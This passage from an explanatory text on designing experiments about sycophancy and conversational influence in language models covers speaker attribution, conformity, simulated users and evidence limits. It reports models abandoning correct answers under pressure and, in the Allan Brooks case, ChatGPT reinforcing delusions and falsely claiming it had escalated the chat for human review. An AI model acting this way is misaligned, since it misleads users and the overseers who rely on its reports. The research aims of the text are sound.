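Replaying the conversations that began with a guess would show only the 6-point direct effect. The split also depends on which change comes first. Changing the messages first and the reply second gives a user-mediated effect of 8 points and a direct effect of 12. The two splits differ because the messages written after a request help more when the request is in the history, so a researcher should report both.

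The study needs random assignment because people who receive an early guess in ordinary use may differ from those who don't, for example by writing vaguer questions. Each person should see only one version, so the study also needs many people. With 200 in each group and one run per person, the 95% interval for the total effect in this example would be about plus or minus 9 points.

The design works best with a single user message between the edited reply and the final answer. In a longer exchange, the model writes new replies during the replay, and the recorded user messages may no longer fit them. Even a single message may not fit the version of the reply that the user never saw. For example, "No, that's too short" doesn't make sense after a reply that asks for information. Readers who don't know the results can mark such cases. If there are many, the split between direct and user-mediated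 effects means little, but the total effect is still valid because it uses only messages that people wrote in response to the reply in the history.

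## Roles, rules and social pressure as experimental variables

Suppose a model has told the man with chest pain that he probably has inflammation around the heart. His next message could be "I think it's a pulled muscle", "My brother thinks it's a pulled muscle" or "Earlier you thought it was a pulled muscle". All three messages contain the same diagnosis and no reason for it. If the model accepts that diagnosis more often after one message than after the others, the difference must come from who supposedly holds the view.

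### The same claim from different speakers

Sycophancy is agreement with a user beyond what the user's evidence warrants. A model that accepts the same claim from anyone may simply be easy to persuade, so a test of sycophancy needs a version in which someone other than the user makes the claim.

It is hard to change the speaker in a prompt without changing anything else. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives models a question with the same wrong answer, presented in one of two ways. Either a note before the question credits the answer to a verified source, or a user who claims to be an expert says after the question that they are "pretty sure" of it. These prompts also differ in wording and position, so the study adds a version with separate fields for the speaker and the claim, and changes only the speaker field.

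*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used eleven objections and found that models agreed more with the aggressive ones. One was "Someone thinks that answer is wrong", and another was "An expert in this field says that answer is definitely wrong". Comparing these two can't isolate the effect of citing an expert, because the expert's objection is also worded with more certainty.

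Models seem to give extra weight to views presented as their own. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models read the same counterargument either with no author named or as something they had written in an earlier session. They changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when told the argument was theirs. Among the Qwen models, the difference was 18.7 points for the smallest and 2.9 for the largest. But naming any author might make an argument more persuasive. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, therefore presented the same position as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. The eight models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were generally most influenced by positions presented as their own.

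The size of the disagreement also matters. Wang and Koch had models judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for another position. Models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when that position was at most two points from their own, and 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. Wang and Koch conclude that models resist distant views, but these percentages alone don't show that the models moved less, because a shift of 0.8 points is 40% of a two-point gap and 16% of a five-point gap. Either way, a comparison between speakers should use positions equally far from the model's own.

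Researchers should test a user's claim about what the model said earlier separately from an edited history. When a user says "Earlier you thought it was a pulled muscle," the model can compare that claim with the conversation in front of it. Writing "a pulled muscle" into an earlier assistant turn changes the conversation itself.

A model should give a user's opinion about chest pain more weight if the user is a cardiologist than if they are a first-year student, because the cardiologist's opinion is better evidence. One way to check whether the model is responding to relevant knowledge is to have the cardiologist give an opinion on tax law as well. If the job title changes the answer about tax as much as the answer about chest pain, the model is probably responding to status instead.

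### Asch's scripted group

The best-known human experiment on agreement under pressure varied how many people held a view. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch describes groups of seven to nine male students who compared the lengths of lines and announced their answers aloud. All but one were confederates, who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. The 123 real subjects went along with them 36.8% of the time, although people judging the lines alone are wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in.

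Subjects were wrong in 3.6% of these trials with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. Larger groups added little. One partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. When the partner joined the majority after six trials, errors rose to about the level of subjects who had never had a partner. They rose less when he left the room instead.

This experiment has replicated fairly well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) tested 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite an analysis of 44 close replications, where the average error rate was 25%. Some small variants, including one with ten Japanese men, found no effect.

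A researcher can write other speakers' answers into a model's conversation history and vary how many speakers there are and whether they all agree. Wang and Koch had one copy of a model give a judgement, read arguments from three other copies with assigned positions, and answer again. The more capable models kept their judgement when only a majority of the three opposed it, but changed it when all three did. Each opponent gave an argument as well as an answer, whereas the confederates in Asch's conformity experiments gave only answers. Attributing the same three arguments to one speaker would show whether the number of speakers matters.

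The model version also leaves out the need to disagree aloud in front of other people. In interviews afterward, some of Asch's subjects said they had concluded the group was right, some said they hadn't wanted to spoil the results, and others said they had been hiding what they took to be a defect in themselves. We can't tell from a model's reply which of these reasons, if any, has a counterpart in the model.

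A well-chosen script can still narrow down the possible reasons for a model's agreement. Normative conformity means going along with others to fit in, as opposed to learning from people who may know better. In the scripted discussions of *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), other speakers endorse a participant in a green shirt. A second participant then gives an opinion while wearing either green or yellow. Shirt colour is no evidence that an opinion is correct, so if the model agrees more with the second participant when they wear green, it is hard to argue that it is learning from someone better informed.

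### A small request before a large one

In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. They phoned women in California and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later, they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing the products there. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only the large request. Among women who had been phoned earlier but asked for nothing, 28% agreed, so the earlier contact alone explains little of the difference.

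This "foot-in-the-door" effect has replicated less well than Asch's. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication that found the effect in Ukraine but not Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013. It also reports that no later study found an effect as large as the original. In *When Manipulation Backfires* (1999), Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger varied the delay between requests and who made the second one. The small request raised agreement to the large one except when the same person made both requests with no delay between them.

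In a harmless version with a model, a user asks it to name one strength of a weak draft and then asks whether the draft is ready to publish. In a second branch, the user asks how many paragraphs the draft has before asking the same final question. If the model's answer is "ready" more often after it has named a strength, the small concession has influenced the later answer.

This tests whether one favourable answer leads to another, as in Armstrong's paired questions. It leaves out the two hours of inconvenience and the three days in between, and the first exchange is still in the model's context word for word. An ordinary chat also matches the one condition in which the technique failed, where the same person made both requests without a delay, so the human results don't clearly predict what a model will do.

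### Assigned roles and the placement of rules

A researcher can instruct the model to act as an adviser, a critic or a fictional character. A model told to act as a critic and find faults will judge a draft more harshly, but this only shows that it is following instructions. To test whether the role's influence lasts, the researcher can copy the conversation, tell the model in the copy that the role is over, ask for a plain assessment, and compare the answer with one from a conversation that never included the role.

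Roles can also change the effect of other variables. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), one model defended a position against another for ten rounds, with or without a description of its challenger's personality. Personal information made models more emotionally accommodating, but its effect on their independence depended on the role they played. Results from an experiment that tests only advisers may therefore not apply to debaters.

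Suppose a company wants to know whether the rule "Answer in one sentence" works better in the system instructions or in a user message. If the system version comes at the start and the user version comes just before the question, they differ in both authority and distance from the question. Where the interface allows system instructions partway through the conversation, the researcher can test both roles in both positions. Testing the effect of repeating the rule also requires a control message of equal length, as with reminders against drift.

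The chest pain example can combine a speaker with a rule. The system instructions tell the model to change its diagnosis only when someone gives new evidence. The rule appears either once, at the start, or again just before the claim about a pulled muscle. Either the man or his brother makes the claim, which is wrong. In this invented experiment, the numbers are the percentages of runs in which the model accepts it:

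| Who makes the claim | Rule stated once | Rule repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 40 | 18 |
| The user's brother | 22 | 16 |

When the rule appears once, the model accepts the claim 18 points more often from the user than from his brother. When it appears twice, the difference is 2 points. The interaction is

(40 − 22) − (18 − 16) = 16 points

Repeating the rule removes most of the extra weight the model gives to the user's opinion. The speaker makes a difference of 10 points when averaged across the two columns, but that figure isn't accurate for either column.

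An interaction in percentage points can disappear on another scale, such as odds. If repeating the rule lowered acceptance from 50% to 20% for the user's claims and from 20% to 6% for the brother's, the speaker effect would fall from 30 points to 14. But attributing the claim to the brother would divide the odds of acceptance by about four with or without the repetition. The repeated rule would therefore have lowered acceptance generally, without specifically reducing deference to the user. In the table, the odds ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.2, so the interaction appears on both scales.

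### Objections that are right

All four versions use a wrong claim, so the repeated rule would look just as effective if it made the model ignore everyone. Many sycophancy tests have the same weakness. They challenge correct answers and count every change as a failure, so a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "Are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17%. If both figures cover the same answers, at least three in ten reversals started from a wrong answer, so the reversal rate overstates how often the question did harm.

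A better design writes both a right and a wrong first answer to each question into the history. Using the model's natural mistakes would mean testing wrong answers on harder questions. The user then objects to each answer in the same tone and gives a reason, which is sound only when the first answer is wrong. Three invented models show why both halves are necessary:

| Model | Abandons a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer |
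|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 8% |
| B | 12% | 80% |
| C | 75% | 82% |

A hardly ever changes its answer when challenged, C nearly always does, and B usually does so only when the objection is good. A test that challenged only right answers would therefore rank A first, even though B responds better to objections. The researcher also needs a control that repeats the question without an objection, as in studies of drift.

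*Not One Belief* (2026) tested part of this design. Challenges that gave no reason turned right answers into wrong ones, but neither these challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong answers. This doesn't show that the models resist correction, because "That's wrong" does little to help a model that doesn't know the right answer. Objections with sound reasons would test this more fairly.

Repeated disagreement seems to sway models more than a single objection. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open-weight models, and all three agreed with a wrong opinion more often after several rounds of it than after one. Objections with no content changed 38.6% of answers in Llama 3.1 8B, 10.7% in Mistral 7B and 0.8% in Gemma 2 9B.

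In *FIGS* (2026), which uses conversations with five user turns, 94% of the sycophancy failures cited by the judge model came after the first reply, compared with 80% if failures were spread evenly. The increase is clearer in the last reply, which had 31% to 33% of the failures instead of the expected 20%. But the users also added flattery and new disclosures as the conversations went on, so repetition alone can't explain the increase. Sending the same objection every time would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the added content.

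### Two weeks of real conversations

Users can also influence a model without objecting to anything, because their past conversations reveal what they are like. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then used these histories to test two kinds of sycophancy.

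The first was excessive agreement. Five models replied to ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if GPT-4o found no suggestion in it that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, after unrelated conversations of the same length, after a student's own conversations, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student drawn from those conversations. The table shows the starting rates for three models and the changes in percentage points:

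| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | not significant |

Claude Sonnet 4 resembled Gemini, with a rise of 2 points after the student's conversations and 33 with the profile. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either.

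For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, unrelated conversations raised agreement nearly as much as the student's own, so most of that increase probably had nothing to do with the student. The comparison is less reliable for Llama because the researchers excluded its nonsensical responses, which followed 55% of the unrelated conversations and 38% of the student's own.

The large effect of memory profiles is hard to interpret because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Giving the model the same instruction with a stranger's profile would test this.

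The figures may also apply to fewer people than they seem to. The regression lets the effect of context vary with gender and politics, so the main coefficient in the equation as published is the effect for participants who were neither men nor liberal. Only eight of the 38 participants were in that group. The effect did not differ significantly in the other groups, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a real difference.

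The second kind was perspective sycophancy, in which a model reflects the user's political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained possible government policies on ten topics, with and without the student's history. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their views. The history made no significant difference on average, but the match improved when the model could guess the student's politics. For each additional point that students gave the guess on a five-point accuracy scale, the match rose by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

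Students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs. Some of these differences would probably also appear between two explanations written without any history, but the study did not make that comparison. Having students also rate explanations written from another participant's history would show how much of the match depends on the student's own history.

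## Who plays the user: scripts, simulated users and people

The students in Jain and colleagues' study wrote their own messages for two weeks, which is rare in research on long conversations. More often, a researcher writes the user's side in advance or has a second model generate it. This choice determines how much the user can react to the model's replies.

| Who plays the user | What the researcher controls | What it distorts | A question it suits |
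|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Every user message, word for word | The user never reacts to a reply | Does moving or rewording this fact change the answer? |
| Script with branching rules | The facts, and the message that follows each foreseen reply | Unforeseen replies get a stock answer | Does the model ask for a missing fact and then use it? |
| Simulated user | The user's goal and information, but not the exact words | Tone, patience and reactions to mistakes | Which failures turn up across thousands of varied conversations? |
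| People | The task, and who gets which version | Samples are small, and volunteers may only be playing a part | How well does the model serve its users? |

A researcher can use several of these methods in turn, for example by finding a failure with simulated users, isolating its cause with a script and then checking how often it happens with people.

### When a fixed script stops making sense

Suppose a researcher scripts the messages of the man with chest pain. The first mentions the pain, and the second is just "Yes", because the researcher expects the model to ask whether the pain eases when he leans forward. In one run, the model asks whether the pain gets worse when he leans forward. The script still sends "Yes", which now means the opposite of what the researcher intended. This gives the model a good reason to doubt that he has inflammation around the heart, and nothing in the transcript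 looks wrong.

If the model had asked how long the pain had lasted, the scripted "Yes" would obviously not have answered the question, and the researcher could have excluded the run. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with recorded replies such as "that one".

A scripted message that makes sense by itself, such as "The pain eases when I lean forward", stays true whatever question comes before it. But it may seem to ignore that question, and the model may repeat it. Scripting the assistant's turns as well removes the mismatch, but then the researcher observes only the model's last reply.

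Branching rules preserve more of the back-and-forth than a fixed script does. If the model asks about leaning forward or another fact on the researcher's list, the man answers. Otherwise he says "I don't know". A person or a program has to decide which rule applies, and a wrong decision sends the model the wrong reply.

The rules also bring back the user-mediated effect, so the experiment no longer isolates order. If an early blood test leads the model to stop asking questions, the man never mentions leaning forward.

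### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user can answer unforeseen questions, provided it keeps to the information it was given. Laban and Hayashi checked this by hand in a sample of conversations from their split-instruction study and found errors in fewer than 5% of them. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of models that use software on a person's behalf, reports that reviewers judged 4 of 312 simulated replies (1.3%) incorrect, based on whether a human with the same information would respond similarly.

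Such checks can't establish that simulated users are realistic. A polite, complete reply looks plausible on its own, and researchers have to compare many simulated messages with many human ones to see that real customers are seldom so polite or complete.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made this comparison on τ-bench, the customer service test that Dongre and colleagues used to study drift. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, and ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks with the same assistant, GPT-5.2. The table compares the people's messages with those of one simulated user:

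| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to give more details at the start than people did, and to complain less. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulated users, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

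The assistant did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex role-playing instructions. A simulated user that is too cooperative but also makes mistakes could therefore produce the same success rate as people by accident.

The study's human data has limits too. The participants were playing customers, and someone paid to rebook an imaginary flight may be less persistent, or less angry, than a stranded traveller. The word counts also cover all the customer's messages, so they can't show how people react specifically to a mistake.

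Better instructions don't easily make simulated users behave more like real people. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some features improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the simulated user can affect an assistant's success rate as much as a new version of the assistant might. They kept GPT-4o as the assistant and replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, which raised the success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

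They then gave people 18 of these tasks, three for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five runs with a simulated user. With American participants, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. The researchers conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy.

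Regression to the mean may explain part of the result for hard tasks, since an assistant that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row 33% of the time. The fall from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way, but each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the drop.

Success was also higher with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the simulated results were further from the human ones for the second group. A test in which one model plays every customer does not show differences like this.

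### When users object

For tests of sycophancy, a simulated user has to object when a person would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed an opinion of the user's. Models then wrote the user's next message from the same history. The table shows how often that message disputed or doubted the assistant's reply:

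| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Luna objected to the assistant's agreement as often as to its disagreement. Its objections depended more on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another model. When the assistant agreed with it, Luna objected 16.2% of the time if the shared opinion was right and 58.1% if it was wrong, so it often argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. Real users objected 7.2% and 12.2% of the time, respectively.

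A sycophancy test with Luna as the user would therefore pressure the model mostly when it is wrong, and giving way is often correct in those cases. Opus came closer to people in how much a challenge changed its behaviour, but it objected far too often overall. Even if a researcher adjusted a simulated user until its average rate of objection looked human, it could still object at the wrong moments.

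Nobody randomly assigned the real users to challenges or endorsements, and the two groups differed in topic and in how long they had been talking. The comparison between real and simulated messages is more reliable, because both continue the same conversations.

### An experiment that measured both sides

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured how far people and a model changed each other's opinions. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. They instructed GPT-4o to argue against the person's initial opinion for at least ten minutes. In one version, they also gave it information about the person's background and views.

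The control group had no conversation. Its members read a fixed statement of the opposing view and could search the web. The table shows the average size of the change in opinion, in either direction, on a five-point scale:

| Condition | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People's ratings moved by 0.75 points without a conversation, perhaps because the statement or their own reflection swayed them, or because they did not rate the topic consistently. After adjustment for topic, talking to the standard chatbot added 0.12 points (95% interval about −0.22 to 0.46). The experiment therefore found no clear effect of conversation on people, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

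The model moved much further than the person, mostly toward neutral. In 133 of the 166 conversations the two sides ended closer together, and the model moved more in 89 of them.

The model's control value needs more caution because it doesn't measure random variation. It is exactly 0 with no variation, apparently because the researchers treated the fixed statement as an unchanged opinion. The model also started near one end of the scale, so random variation could shift its opinion almost only toward the person's. A better control would be an equally long conversation in which the user expresses no opinion.

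Jiang and colleagues also conclude that personalisation amplified the changes. For the model, the difference between the two chatbots was 0.29 points. The published averages and standard deviations give an interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.62, which includes zero, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The paper gives a total of 259 participants, but its group sizes add up to 249.

### Convergence in syntax and wording

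People who talk to each other gradually adopt each other's sentence structures. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) tested whether models do the same. They gave copies of a model 17 speaking styles and had the copies discuss what makes a day a good day.

Researchers took each grammatical structure that one speaker used in the second half of a conversation and checked whether the partner had used it in the first half. They then made the same check against a random speaker from another conversation. If matches are more common with the partner than with the random speaker, the two partners have probably influenced each other.

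For a structure of average frequency, being in the same conversation raised the odds of a match by about 22% for GPT-4o and about 26% in 650 telephone conversations between people. The effect was larger for Llama 3 8B, but the paper gives two different values for it. When the researchers followed one pair of styles through about 500 conversations per model, the similarity grew gradually from start to finish.

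But the comparison with other conversations controls only for the general topic, and two speakers in the same conversation also share a more specific subject. If both describe breakfast, they may use similar sentences without copying each other.

The task also matters. In *Large Language Model Discourse Dynamics*, Chaiyakul, Rosen and Dale had models debate, explain or reach agreement on 30 topics, and measured how similar their turns were in meaning. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, a simple statistical classifier could identify the task from the pattern of similarity 63% of the time, against 33% by chance, and debates were the most distinctive. Comparing convergence between a debate and a friendly discussion would therefore mix the effect of the task with that of the speakers.

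Both studies paired models with models, so they don't show how a model adapts to a person. A researcher could script the same facts in a terse style and a chatty one, and compare the model's later replies. The comparison would also help in studies of drift, because a model whose replies become less formal may only be matching the user's style. Conversations between models can also end in repeating patterns. Kandra and colleagues left out 12 of their 136 GPT-4o conversations for this reason.

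### Reading recorded talk turn by turn

Counting words or objections leaves out how each message responds to the one before. Conversation analysis, a branch of sociology, studies this in detailed transcripts of recorded talk. In a 1974 paper, Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described how people take turns without agreeing on an order in advance. At a point where a turn could end, the speaker may choose who goes next, for example by asking someone a question. Otherwise anyone else may start, and if nobody does, the speaker may continue.

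A chat assistant works differently, because the software requires the model to reply after every message, whether or not the user has finished. Someone who types "I have chest pain" and means to add more gets an answer first. This may explain some of the early answers in the split-instruction experiments.

A reply shows how the speaker has treated the previous turn. Suppose the man writes "It's worse at night". If the model suggests extra pillows, it has treated the message as a request for comfort, whereas if it asks about fever, it has treated the message as a report of a symptom. If the man then writes "No, I meant the pain is new", he is correcting the model's interpretation, which analysts call repair. Repair gives researchers evidence of a misunderstanding without a probe question, though users may let some misunderstandings pass.

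The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students break unspoken expectations to reveal them. When an acquaintance mentioned a flat tyre, one student asked what she meant by "flat tyre", and she reacted with hostility. In another experiment, students asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers came from a random list, yet the students generally found sensible advice in them. A human user may therefore make sense of a reply that doesn't fit, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the model understood.

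Researchers can use the same technique on a model by scripting a user reply that has nothing to do with the model's question, and a fitting reply as the control. They then record whether the model repeats its question, ignores the mismatch or invents a connection.

Recording this consistently requires a coding scheme, with a written definition and examples for each category. Two coders apply it separately, without knowing which condition a reply comes from. Because they will sometimes agree by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

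kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of replies, that is much less impressive when the category is rare, because they would agree more often by chance. If each labels half of the replies as objections, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each labels only 10% as objections, chance agreement is 82% (0.1² + 0.9²) and kappa is 0.44.

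In Huang's study, agreement (kappa) was between 0.63 and 0.75 when two models coded the same messages, and 0.91 when one model coded them twice. No person coded any messages under the study's scheme, so the two models could have made the same mistakes.

Even perfect agreement would not settle where to draw the line between categories. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages were of the "I meant ..." kind, which the scheme counts as repair, not objection. When a model classified 40 of these messages, it labelled 19 as giving the request a new interpretation and 19 as insisting on it in other words. If all "I meant ..." messages are counted as objections, Luna and real users no longer differ in sensitivity to a challenge.

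### One transcript of a million words

Close reading can also start from a single case. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a Canadian user, Allan Brooks, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Fortune (2025), the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, and Brooks stopped believing this after about three weeks with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

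In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) writes that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report their conversation to OpenAI, it claimed to have escalated the matter and manually triggered an internal warning. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it claimed that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do any of this.

One transcript is enough to prove that this can happen. It also records the order of events. The false claim persisted after a direct question about whether it was true and reappeared hours later, which a test with single questions would have missed. Researchers can turn this sequence into an experiment by scripting a request for a report, a challenge and a later request for an update.

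Adler also ran automatic classifiers, developed by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, on part of the transcript. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. These figures come from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. If Adler drew the sample at random and the classifiers were right, the 85% figure would be accurate to within about 5 points for this transcript.

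The transcript still wouldn't give a rate for other users. Brooks's case became known because it went badly, and the transcript can't show how many similar conversations ended harmlessly. It also doesn't identify a cause. ChatGPT's agreement may have strengthened his beliefs, his growing conviction may have drawn more agreement from ChatGPT, or both. We have no version of the conversation in which ChatGPT disagreed early on, and no ordinary conversations to show how often the classifiers find "unwavering agreement" in them.

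Studying more cases helps only partly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 codes to 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after either side expressed romantic interest. Romantic messages might keep people talking, or people who were already deeply involved might send more of them.

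The study includes only people who reported harm. Estimating how often such conversations occur would require a random sample of all users.

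## What behavioural evidence can and cannot establish

Suppose a researcher gives a model 120 cases of chest pain, with the facts of each case spread over four messages, and runs every case ten times in each of two orders. The model replies to each message in its own words and then answers a closed question about the diagnosis. It names a heart attack in 62% of runs when the blood test comes early and in 54% when it comes late. The researcher could draw several conclusions from this 8-point order effect, and the stronger ones need more assumptions:

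| Conclusion | What else has to be true | Why it may be false |
|---|---|---|
| The order changed these replies | Only the order differed, and the gap exceeds the noise | The provider may have updated the model partway through |
| Order matters in this kind of conversation | The cases and messages are typical | Real patients don't write like case reports |
| It matters in other models and later versions | They resemble the model tested | Effects can differ in size and direction between models |
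| It works by a particular mechanism | Other mechanisms predict something different | Several can produce the same 8 points |
| The model's beliefs or character changed | The change goes beyond one answer and one role | The model may be continuing a part |
| The model is not sensitive to order (if a study finds no significant gap) | The study would have found any effect big enough to matter | It may have been too small, or used the wrong settings |

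### From these replies to other conversations and models

The evidence is strongest for the first conclusion, because the researcher controls both histories and can run the two orders in random sequence over the same days. For these 120 cases, the 95% interval is 8 points, plus or minus at most about 4. But this result is about rates, and the model names a heart attack in more than half of the runs even when the test comes late, so the researcher can't tell which individual replies the order changed.

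To generalise to similar cases, the researcher must allow for differences between them. If the order effect varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval widens to plus or minus 5.4. The wider interval accounts for chance in which cases were drawn, but not for bias in how the researcher chose them. Doctors tend to publish cases with surprising diagnoses, and early evidence may mislead more often in those than in an ordinary emergency. The researcher could test for this bias with a second set of cases from a clinic's records, in patients' own words.

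For a claim about models in general, the sample size is the number of models. Suppose five models have order effects of 8, 3, 11, −2 and 5 points. The average is 5, but a 95% prediction interval for a sixth model runs from about −10 to 20, no matter how many cases each model was tested on. This interval also assumes that the five are a random sample, but researchers usually pick models that are popular or cheap to run.

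A later version of the same model may behave like a different model. Kaplan describes a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) that found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked one version the same questions again, its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

### Whether the measure fits its name

The researcher may want to call the 8 points "anchoring", meaning that the model gives too much weight to its first impression. Anchoring is a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) breaks construct validity into several parts, such as whether the tasks cover everything important about the construct and whether the results are relevant to real settings.

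Two of the parts concern correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of the same construct should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity). The researcher could measure the order effect again in the model's written advice to the patient, and separately measure how much the model favours whichever diagnosis comes first in the closed question. If the 120 order effects correlate at 0.6 with those in the advice and at 0.1 with the preference for the first option, the name "anchoring" becomes more plausible. If the two correlations are swapped, the closed question probably causes much of the effect.

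The name also implies that the early test gets *too much* weight, which the gap alone can't show. The same facts should lead to the same diagnosis, so at least one of the two rates is wrong. But if 62% of the patients really had heart attacks, the late test may be getting too little weight.

A test can give fairly stable scores without measuring what it is named for. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. The scores were moderately reliable when the researchers varied the items and prompts, but they did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. A researcher who gives such a test every five turns may therefore be measuring drift in how the model answers questionnaires rather than in how it behaves in other tasks.

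### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. If a model gives worse diagnoses when the blood test result comes late in the conversation, it may have failed to work out the diagnosis, or it may have worked it out and failed to express it.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, found evidence of the second kind of failure. They showed models the same proposed answers to questions and changed only how the models had to reply, for example by asking "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" instead of "Is the proposed answer correct?", or by making "No" mean correct. They also fitted a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal state whether the proposed answer is correct, and scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct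 answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 is guessing).

The formula scored 0.815 with the ordinary question and 0.650 with the negated one. The researchers then removed from the formula the parts of the internal state that changed with the reply instructions, which raised its score with the negated question to 0.802. Across four changed instructions, the average score fell by 0.127 for the models' own verdicts and by only 0.024 for the corrected formula. Most of the information was therefore still in the model when its replies got worse.

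A wrong reply is weak evidence that a model can't work out the answer. Someone without internal access can ask the question in several formats. Unless it is a fluke, a right answer in any format shows that the model has the ability, but wrong answers in all of them don't show that it lacks it. Looking inside the model would not have helped without the correction, though, because the uncorrected formula did as badly as the verdicts, losing 0.129. These experiments changed the reply instructions for single questions, and long conversations may cause a different kind of failure.

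### Several mechanisms, one result

Two mechanisms would each produce the invented result. In the first, the model gives the blood test slightly more weight when it comes early, which adds 0.33 to the log-odds of a heart attack and raises the rate from 54% to 62%.

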